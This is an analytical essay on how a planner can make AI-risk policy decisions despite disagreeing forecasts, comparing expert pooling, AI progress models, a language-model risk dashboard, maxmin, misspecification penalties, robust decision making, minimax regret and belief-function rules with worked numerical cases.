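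Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed changes low risk estimates proportionally much more than high ones. Suppose a skeptic's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The total risk is then about 0.6%, six times the original figure. If a concerned person's argument implies 20%, with the same 5% chance of a flaw and a risk of 1% in that case, the total is about 19%. A skeptic may have allowed for this already, and the 10% is a guess. But someone who says 0.1% has to be very confident in their reasoning as well as in its conclusion.

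Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in August 2024 in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She thinks people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible". They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

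To show what numbers add, she imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk by itself contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the original estimate. The error supports her side of the debate, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and would become worrying after such an attack.

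Hickman also defends forecasts that change when someone repeats the exercise, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a flaw. On Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions. This is good evidence for forecasting in general, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, but it doesn't help much with forecasts of extinction, because the Ukraine question had an answer within weeks.

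The remaining dispute is largely about who has to justify what. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. One reader objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that a policy should help in that case too. If inaction could lead to deaths, a planner has to compare the mistake of restricting people needlessly with the mistake of doing too little, whoever carries the burden of proof.

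Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the essay's aim when they republished it in October 2026. Their message is for officials who receive forecasters' probabilities and may take them for the output of a tested method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or expect AI safety advocates to stop using probabilities. Hickman could accept much of their message, since she thinks the exact spread of the estimates matters less to officials than the warning signs forecasters identify.

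### Counting views that aren't independent

Hickman compares a crowd of forecasters, whose estimates are combined into one, to an ensemble model. Climate scientists have learned to be careful with ensembles because some of the models in them are closely related and so don't give independent estimates.

In 2013, Reto Knutti and colleagues drew a family tree of climate models based on the models' simulated temperature and rainfall. Models that shared an atmosphere component tended to sit on neighbouring branches, and new models resembled the ones they were developed from. Norway's model, for example, used an atmosphere component from the American National Center for Atmospheric Research, and an Australian model used one from the UK Met Office. Counting countries or institutions therefore overestimates the number of independent models.

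Gab Abramowitz and colleagues cautioned in a 2019 review that similar results don't prove two models are dependent, since the models may share a mistake or may both be right about the planet. Dependence should be judged by the models' errors. There is no agreed way to measure it, and Abramowitz's team recommended testing any system of weights on data that weren't used to set it.

The 20 climate densities also overlap in their sources. They come from 16 studies, four of which appear twice with different priors. Forest's group supplied four of the densities, two in 2002 and two in 2006, so equal weights give that group a fifth of the total. Three other studies varied the settings of the same Met Office atmosphere model.

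A standard formula shows how fast extra members lose their value. If n estimates have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones and 100 experts are worth 1.98. The total can never exceed two, however many people the organisers recruit.

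Double counting can change a decision. In the second invented case from earlier, supporters expected a policy to cut the risk from 8% to 1%, and opponents expected it to raise the risk from 15% to 16%. With one prior from each side, the ambiguity-averse planner (κ = 0.1) rejected the policy. If she instead interviews two supporters who learned their shared view from the same report, and lists them separately, the supporters' prior gets two-thirds of the weight. The policy then scores −10.70 against −10.91 for doing nothing, so she adopts it even though the second supporter gave her no new information. A maxmin planner would be unaffected, because repeating a prior doesn't change which one is worst.

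AI experts' errors are probably not independent, although this can't be checked by comparing code, as it can for climate models. Many of the experts know each other and read the same few reports. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which a high estimate signals commitment. The 2022 tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, because scoring them against outcomes would have meant waiting until 2100. Researchers had found this method about as good as ordinary scoring for questions about Covid-19 policies. But when evidence is scarce, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to stay close to the last published median, so future surveys could converge even if nobody has learned anything.

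Choosing a different group of forecasters can matter more than adding members to the original group. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that his own group, Samotsvety, expected AI to bring more radical change than did the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute had picked for its tournament. Members of both groups had good short-term records. Recruiting a hundred more people from either network would probably not remove the difference.

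If every expert has read the same accurate accident report, they should all take it into account, but a planner should count the report only once. She could partly correct for the overlap by asking each expert which evidence influenced them most and treating those who give the same answer as only partly independent. She would have to rely on the experts' memories, whereas climate modellers can use the code to check how their models are related.

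### Models of AI progress and a panel of language models

Some researchers have tried to base views of AI's future on calculation. Of their models, GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, is the most similar to DICE. Its designers call it an integrated assessment model, climate economists' term for a model that joins a physical or technical system to the economy.

In GATE, investment in chips and research raises the "effective compute" available for AI, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Automation raises output, some of the output goes into more chips, and the cycle repeats. The user has to specify how much effective compute it would take to automate everything, which nobody has measured. The model then produces paths for investment, automation and growth, but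 no probability of catastrophe. It could still help a planner estimate how much consumption people would lose during a pause.

The AI Futures model, released at the end of 2025 by the organisation behind *AI 2027*, calculates how quickly AI could speed up AI research. Its estimate of when AI can take over a company's coding depends partly on the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. Later stages depend on AI's "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run. The developers give each uncertain quantity a distribution and run the model many times to produce a distribution of dates for each stage.

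This resembles the second step of Forest's study more than the third. Forest could reject combinations of settings that failed to reproduce the measured warming of the ocean and air, but there is no record of AI systems with superhuman research taste to compare with a simulation. The developers must choose how long a time horizon would be enough to replace human coders and whether each doubling of that horizon gets easier. They also use judgement to adjust the results for influences the model leaves out. Like GATE, the model does not simulate catastrophe, so someone would have to add the chance that such systems are misaligned and the chance that people fail to contain them.

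In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that gives a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The headline figure is the median of answers from four leading language models. The table compares it with the median answers to a similar question from the human experts in LEAP, the institute's survey panel.

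| By the end of | Four language models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The dashboard asks the question automatically, but each probability it collects is a language model's judgement. The 6% does not come from a simulation of AI development. People at the institute chose the definition of catastrophe, the wording of the question and the rule for combining the answers.

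The models can answer hundreds of related questions more easily than a human panel could, and can answer them again whenever there is news. They can also answer conditional questions. On the assumption that AI capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The launch paper also includes preliminary forecasts for different policies, which are closer to what a planner needs than any headline figure.

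In support of the models' forecasts, the institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But Alexander says that the AI forecasters that do this well are usually specialised systems, that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, and that researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to less ordinary questions. The benchmark's questions have answers fairly soon, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record of accuracy helps with a question such as whether there will be a catastrophe in 2050. Their objection applies to AI forecasters as much as to human ones.

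The panel is also small. At launch it had four models from only two companies: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so the other two models must have answered between about 4.5% and 7.5%. Anthropic's two models therefore differed by a factor of at least three, so models from the same developer can disagree widely. Three of the four answers were close together, and the median doesn't show how much lower the fourth was.

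The panel's membership changes too, because the institute uses the eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities. In October, Harford gave the dashboard's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. A fall like that could come from news about AI, a new model joining the panel, or ordinary variation in the answers, and only the first would give a planner reason to change her mind about the risk.

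Language models learn from human writing, which includes decades of argument about AI catastrophe and many of the published estimates. If a planner puts AIRO's 6% in her set of priors beside the human experts' 2%, she may be counting some of the same opinions twice. Researchers could test this by training a model on text without the published estimates and asking it the same question.

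## Decision methods that ask less of the priors

A planner who can't tell how many independent opinions she has collected may want a method that relies on them less. The two invented cases from earlier can be used to test such methods. In case 1, the more worried camp expects an expensive safeguard to halve the risk, and the skeptics expect it to achieve nothing. In case 2, the more worried camp expects a cheaper policy to backfire.

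### When every model may be wrong

Maxmin expected utility and the smooth ambiguity model both assume that one of the priors in the set is right. A set of models is misspecified when every model in it is wrong in a way that matters to the decision. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent distinguish ambiguity, where a planner doesn't know how much weight each model deserves, from misspecification, where she doesn't know how a model's own predictions might be flawed.

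Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give a rule for a planner who faces both. She starts with a set Q of "structured" models, which have some scientific reasoning behind them. She also considers "unstructured" models, which are simply other probability distributions, and uses them to check how badly a policy could do if the structured models are somewhat wrong. In the version that is easiest to compute, the score of policy a is

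V(a) = the lowest value, over all distributions p, of EU_p(a) + λ D(p, Q).

D(p, Q) is the distance from p to the nearest model in Q. The usual measure is relative entropy, which for a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't is

R(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p and q are the probabilities the two models give to the catastrophe. The distance is zero when they agree and grows as they move apart. Because the rule adds λ times the distance to the score, a far-fetched distribution has little influence on the result. A smaller λ means more fear of misspecification, and if λ is infinite the rule becomes maxmin. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the climate equations.)

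To use the rule, the planner needs a value for λ and each camp's risk estimate under each policy. For each policy, she finds the worst penalised distribution for each camp and keeps the lower of the two scores. If a catastrophe is worth −100, the worst distribution multiplies a camp's odds of catastrophe by e^(100/λ). When λ is 100, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so a risk of 20% becomes 40% and a risk of 0.1% becomes 0.27%.

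| Scores with λ = 100 | Case 1, without policy | Case 1, with policy | Case 2, without policy | Case 2, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp that sees more risk | −29.54 | −21.86 | −22.93 | −26.29 |
| Camp that sees less risk | −0.17 | −6.17 | −12.88 | −3.70 |
| Lowest | −29.54 | −21.86 | −22.93 | −26.29 |
| Average | −14.86 | −14.01 | −17.91 | −15.00 |

A planner who goes by the lowest score makes the same choices as under maxmin, adopting the safeguard in case 1 and rejecting the policy in case 2. But *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a framework that separates fear of misspecification from pessimism about which camp is right. If the planner averages the two camps' scores instead, she adopts both policies. She adopts the safeguard in case 1, which the ordinary neutral planner rejected, because the concerned camp's expected benefit, before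 costs, grows from 10 to about 14, while the skeptics' stays at zero.

The rule's definition of "near" makes it harder to defend. At λ = 100, the planner protects herself against odds that are wrong by a factor of about 2.7, but the odds of the concerned and skeptical camps in case 1 differ by a factor of 250. She therefore makes some allowance for a skeptic who has misjudged a number, but hardly any for one who has the wrong picture of how AI will develop. Distance also depends only on the probability of catastrophe, so a model in which AI systems seize power and one in which people misuse AI are at distance zero if the risk is 5% in both.

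Adding detail to the models creates another problem. With the distances that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call divergences, which include relative entropy, a distribution is infinitely far from any model that gives zero probability to an event that is possible under the distribution. If a model of Narayanan and Kapoor's view gives superintelligence zero probability, every distribution in which superintelligence might appear is infinitely far from that model, though such a distribution could still be near the concerned camp's model. Any distribution that includes a catastrophe neither camp has imagined is infinitely far from both models, so the planner ignores that catastrophe.

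The rule relaxes only one of the climate method's five assumptions, the requirement that each prior have a documented source, and only for the unstructured models. Common states and outcomes become more important under the rule, because distance can't be measured without them.

*Robust Social Planning* proves that, under its main assumptions, a planner who fears misspecification always adopts one person's beliefs instead of blending several people's. She regards a mixture as a statistical artefact with less support than either of the original beliefs. Blending becomes possible if people have different tastes and some of them share at least one belief. Otherwise, a planner who wanted to hedge between the AI camps would have to adopt one camp's beliefs entirely.

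### Looking for the conditions in which a policy fails

Policy analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method that begins with the policies rather than the probabilities. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls this "running the analysis backward". In Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, it combines scenarios with computer models that test strategies against many possible futures. In outline:

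1. The people affected by a decision list the available policies, the uncertain quantities and the outcomes they care about.
2. Analysts run each policy through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions and run the model again.

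*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the board game Othello. You test simple strategies on a few billion games instead of predicting an opponent's moves. Turning over as many pieces as possible does terribly, while keeping as many moves open as possible does fairly well except in the endgame and a few other situations. You then play the better strategy, watch for those situations and prepare a response to them.

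In Case 1, let r be today's risk and f the fraction of it that the safeguard would remove. The safeguard costs 6 and a catastrophe costs 100, so the safeguard is worthwhile when r × f exceeds 6%. The concerned camp's figures put r × f at 10%. With the skeptics' risk of 0.1%, even a perfect safeguard would not be worthwhile. The planner can find this boundary without deciding who is right, and can use it to choose which questions to ask.

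She has to be more careful about counting scenarios. If analysts spread r evenly between 0.1% and 25%, and f evenly between 0 and 1, the safeguard is worthwhile in 42% of the scenarios. If they instead space r so that each value is the same multiple of the last, it is worthwhile in only 12%. Both sets of scenarios cover the same range, but the choice of spacing is in effect a prior, much like a flat prior on climate sensitivity.

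The clearest application to AI policy is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study of automation. It distinguishes automation that replaces workers from automation that improves processes machines already perform. Sytsma simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of scenarios, which varied the speed of automation, its effect on productivity and other factors. The best-performing packages all strongly encouraged improvements to existing automation, whatever the policy objective. One measure of success is the share of scenarios with the desired outcome, which depends on spacing in the way just described. The outcomes in the study are economic growth and inequality, so a package that did well in every scenario could still be a bad choice if AI might cause a catastrophe.

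Another RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), compares an economy in which AI agents do much of the research with one in which AI remains a tool. Forgoing the agent-led economy until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP. If forgoing it cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, avoiding the catastrophe would have to be worth at least 12 to 28 years of GDP. With a cut of 0.1 points, the figure would be 1,200 to 2,800 years. A planner could present these thresholds to both camps without first settling how dangerous AI is.

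Most of the other recent work recommends the method without applying it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments choose preparations by how useful they are across many futures and how cheaply they protect against the worst ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that organisations which can't agree on probabilities can still say how they would respond to particular events. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file such plans, with the thresholds that would trigger them and the resources set aside. Some might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could also inform the risk estimates, because the chance that rivals follow a pause depends on plans like these.

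Plans of this kind need observable triggers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests reconsidering slow-progress scenarios if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. According to the LessWrong proposal, some triggers may come too late to prepare, especially where companies or governments keep the relevant information secret.

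Robust decision making doesn't need documented priors, at least until the planner has to choose between policies that fail in different conditions. People also don't have to agree on whether a policy helps or harms, because some scenarios can have it backfiring, and the model can let a policy change the risk. Analysts can report extinction, accidents and concentrated power separately instead of combining them into one utility. But they still need a model, and AI risk has no fixed rules like those that let a computer play a billion valid games of Othello. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several models, and the two camps could each supply one if both models could take the same policies as inputs. The LessWrong proposal says its author hadn't seen any computational work of this kind in AI governance. Sytsma's study is an exception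 for economic policy, but nobody seems to have published a similar study of catastrophe.

### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

Someone also has to think of the scenarios. A computer can vary the numbers in a model, but it won't add a kind of disaster that the modellers left out. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet, and propose a procedure for shrinking the last group.

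One proposal for estimating AI risk is modelled on an exercise from the American Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The program asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the time, the amount of explosive and the wind. Nothing like it had happened, but the scenario was detailed enough for the insurers to estimate their losses. For AI, an agency would write the scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and the damage. The agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and repeat the process with a new scenario.

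Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems sensible, since writers who had to price their own stories might avoid ones that were hard to price. They also argue that pricing tempers pessimism, because the underwriters have to give a vivid story an explicit probability.

The Atlanta exercise mainly required estimates of losses, though, and the AI version would require probabilities too. Underwriters know what buildings and medical treatment cost, but this doesn't help them judge how likely AI systems are to escape control. A story with an exact date and street corner will also almost certainly not happen as written, so someone has to decide which similar events its probability covers. The procedure could provide a better list of scenarios for robust decision making and more outcomes for misspecification rules, but it doesn't solve the problem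 of where the probabilities come from.

### Minimising regret

Sytsma's simulations and the climate study of 100 model structures also measured regret, a policy's shortfall from the best one available. In 1951 Savage suggested minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

The planner still needs each policy's expected utility under each prior, but not second-order weights or a measure of ambiguity aversion. For each prior, she finds the highest expected utility that any policy achieves and subtracts each policy's expected utility from it to get that policy's regret. She then compares the policies by their largest regret across the priors.

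| Regret | Case 1, without policy | Case 1, with policy | Case 2, without policy | Case 2, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp that sees more risk | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Camp that sees less risk | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Largest | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Under minimax regret, she rejects the safeguard in case 1 and adopts the disputed policy in case 2, the opposite of her choices under maxmin. Maxmin uses only the more pessimistic camp's forecast, while minimax regret also counts her expected loss under the less worried camp's forecast.

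The neutral planner makes the same choices. With only two options and two priors that disagree about which is better, the policy has the smaller maximum regret exactly when one camp's expected gain from it exceeds the other's expected loss. Averaging the camps with equal weights gives the same test, so a planner who minimizes maximum regret acts as if the weights were 50:50, even though she states none.

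The two rules can lead to different choices when there are more priors or options. Suppose case 1 also includes a pause, which costs 12. The concerned camp expects the pause to cut the risk from 20% to 1%, while the skeptics again expect no effect.

| | Do nothing | Safeguard | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, concerned camp | −20 | −16 | −13 |
| Expected utility, skeptics | −0.1 | −6.1 | −12.1 |
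| Largest regret | 7 | 6 | 12 |

The planner now chooses the safeguard, which she rejected when the pause wasn't available. She doesn't choose the pause, but having it as an option raises the standard by which the concerned camp judges inaction. Someone who wanted the safeguard could get it adopted by proposing a pause that had no chance of success. With the same figures, a neutral planner would still do nothing and a maxmin planner would choose the pause.

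One can defend this by arguing that regret should depend on what else the planner could have done. But in a political process, it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the list of options.

Minimax regret avoids double counting when several experts share one view, because listing the same prior twice doesn't change the largest regret. But one badly supported prior can determine the choice of policy if it implies an enormous loss, and the planner can't reduce its influence without bringing back weights. The rule requires a common scale of outcomes and a risk estimate for each policy, but it doesn't require a way to learn or agreement among the camps on a policy's direction. Someone still has to decide which priors belong in the set.

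### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn would change what the planner asks the experts, not how she combines their expected utilities. His three-part opinions consist of certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). "Belief" in catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. "Plausibility" is 1 − N, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Probability is again C / (C + N).

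| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The expert in the first row claims to know all there is to know and thinks catastrophe will probably not happen. The expert in the second has almost no evidence either way. A survey that collects only probabilities would record 25% for both, but the planner would have much more reason to pay for research if her experts were like the second one. The second expert's figure also depends on the method used to convert beliefs to a probability. Another common method, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, would leave the first expert at 25% but put the second at 49.9%.

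Combining experts' judgments also requires choosing how to treat conflict between them. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest to no catastrophe, leaving nothing for ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their certainties gives 0.03 for agreement that catastrophe will happen and 0.68 for agreement that it won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other two numbers by their sum, 0.71.

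| What the analyst assumes about the two experts | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| Everything except C is ignorance | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| No ignorance, but only 30% reliable | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can produce a combined Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the rule. The rules differ most when experts who claim to be certain contradict each other, as the AI camps may well do.

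If both camps assign no mass to ignorance, Dempster's rule combines the concerned camp's 25% and the skeptics' 0.1% into a probability of 0.03%, which is lower than either estimate. The rule treats 25% as independent evidence against catastrophe because it is below one half. Yager's rule also gives a Belief of about 0.03%, but its Plausibility is 25%.

Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, as many AI experts have, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average and would combine the two camps' estimates into one of about 1.8%.

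Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining evidence is always best and that some lead to paradoxes. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Both give a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Under Dempster's rule the tumour becomes certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has excluded.

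Lohn also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Experts have had more practice with probabilities and may estimate them more accurately. His main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, and he accepts that probability may be the best tool.

The method helps the planner because an expert no longer has to turn ignorance into a complete prior. The questions about evidence for and against catastrophe may also reveal where an opinion came from. She and the experts still need to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and she would need a triplet for every policy and a rule for choosing between policies. One such rule is to assume the worst about everything the experts don't know. She would then treat the second expert in the table as giving catastrophe a 99.7% probability, and she might accept almost any drawback in a measure that seemed likely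 to prevent one. Lohn warns that Plausibility isn't always an upper bound on probability, so even this cautious use of it needs a separate justification.

### The case for one averaged prior

A Bayesian could conclude that all these choices make the planner's problem worse. If she instead gave each camp a weight, averaged their expected utilities and chose the policy with the highest result, she wouldn't need λ, a measure of ambiguity aversion or a rule for handling conflict. Having an unpopular proposal on the list also couldn't change how she ranked the others. Savage knew that people's opinions are often vague. According to *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, he told the philosopher Karl Popper in 1957 that if he knew a good mathematical model of vagueness, "I would adopt it, but I despair of finding one."

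Averaging also makes it easy to see which weights would change a decision. In case 1, the safeguard is worth its cost if the concerned camp deserves more than 60% of the weight. In case 2, the policy fails if its opponents get more than 62.5%. The planner only has to judge whether the weights fall above or below these thresholds. If she uses maxmin or minimax regret instead, she acts as if she had chosen particular weights but doesn't state them, so nobody can challenge them.

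The Bayesian's best argument against maxmin is that it can place no value on learning. Suppose the planner could find out which camp is right before deciding on the safeguard. With equal weights, her expected utility would rise from −10.05 to −8.05, so the answer is worth 2 units of utility to her. It would be worth nothing to a maxmin planner, because her worst case is −16 whether or not she learns the answer first. It seems perverse to value research on AI risk at zero because the worst answer is bad. The objection doesn't apply to ambiguity aversion in general, since a planner who uses the smooth ambiguity model with κ = 0.1 would value the answer at about 1.3.

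The planner has to average complete views, including what each camp expects the policy to do. In case 1, the concerned camp expects the safeguard to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points and the skeptics expect no reduction, so the average reduction is 5 points. Averaging the parts separately gives only 2.5 points, because the average risk is about 10% and the camps expect the safeguard to remove a quarter of it on average. If the safeguard cost 4 instead of 6, a planner who averaged the parts separately would wrongly reject it.

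Even when done properly, averaging needs the same things from the camps as the smooth ambiguity model does, including a common scale of outcomes and a risk estimate for each policy. It is simpler because the planner stops distinguishing disagreement from ordinary risk. Ellsberg and Savage disagreed about whether that is a mistake. Under averaging, once the camps have given their estimates, the decision depends entirely on the weights. A planner who gives the concerned camp 55% would reject the safeguard in case 1, and one who gives it 65% would adopt it. The forecasting record so far offers little evidence for either weight over the other.
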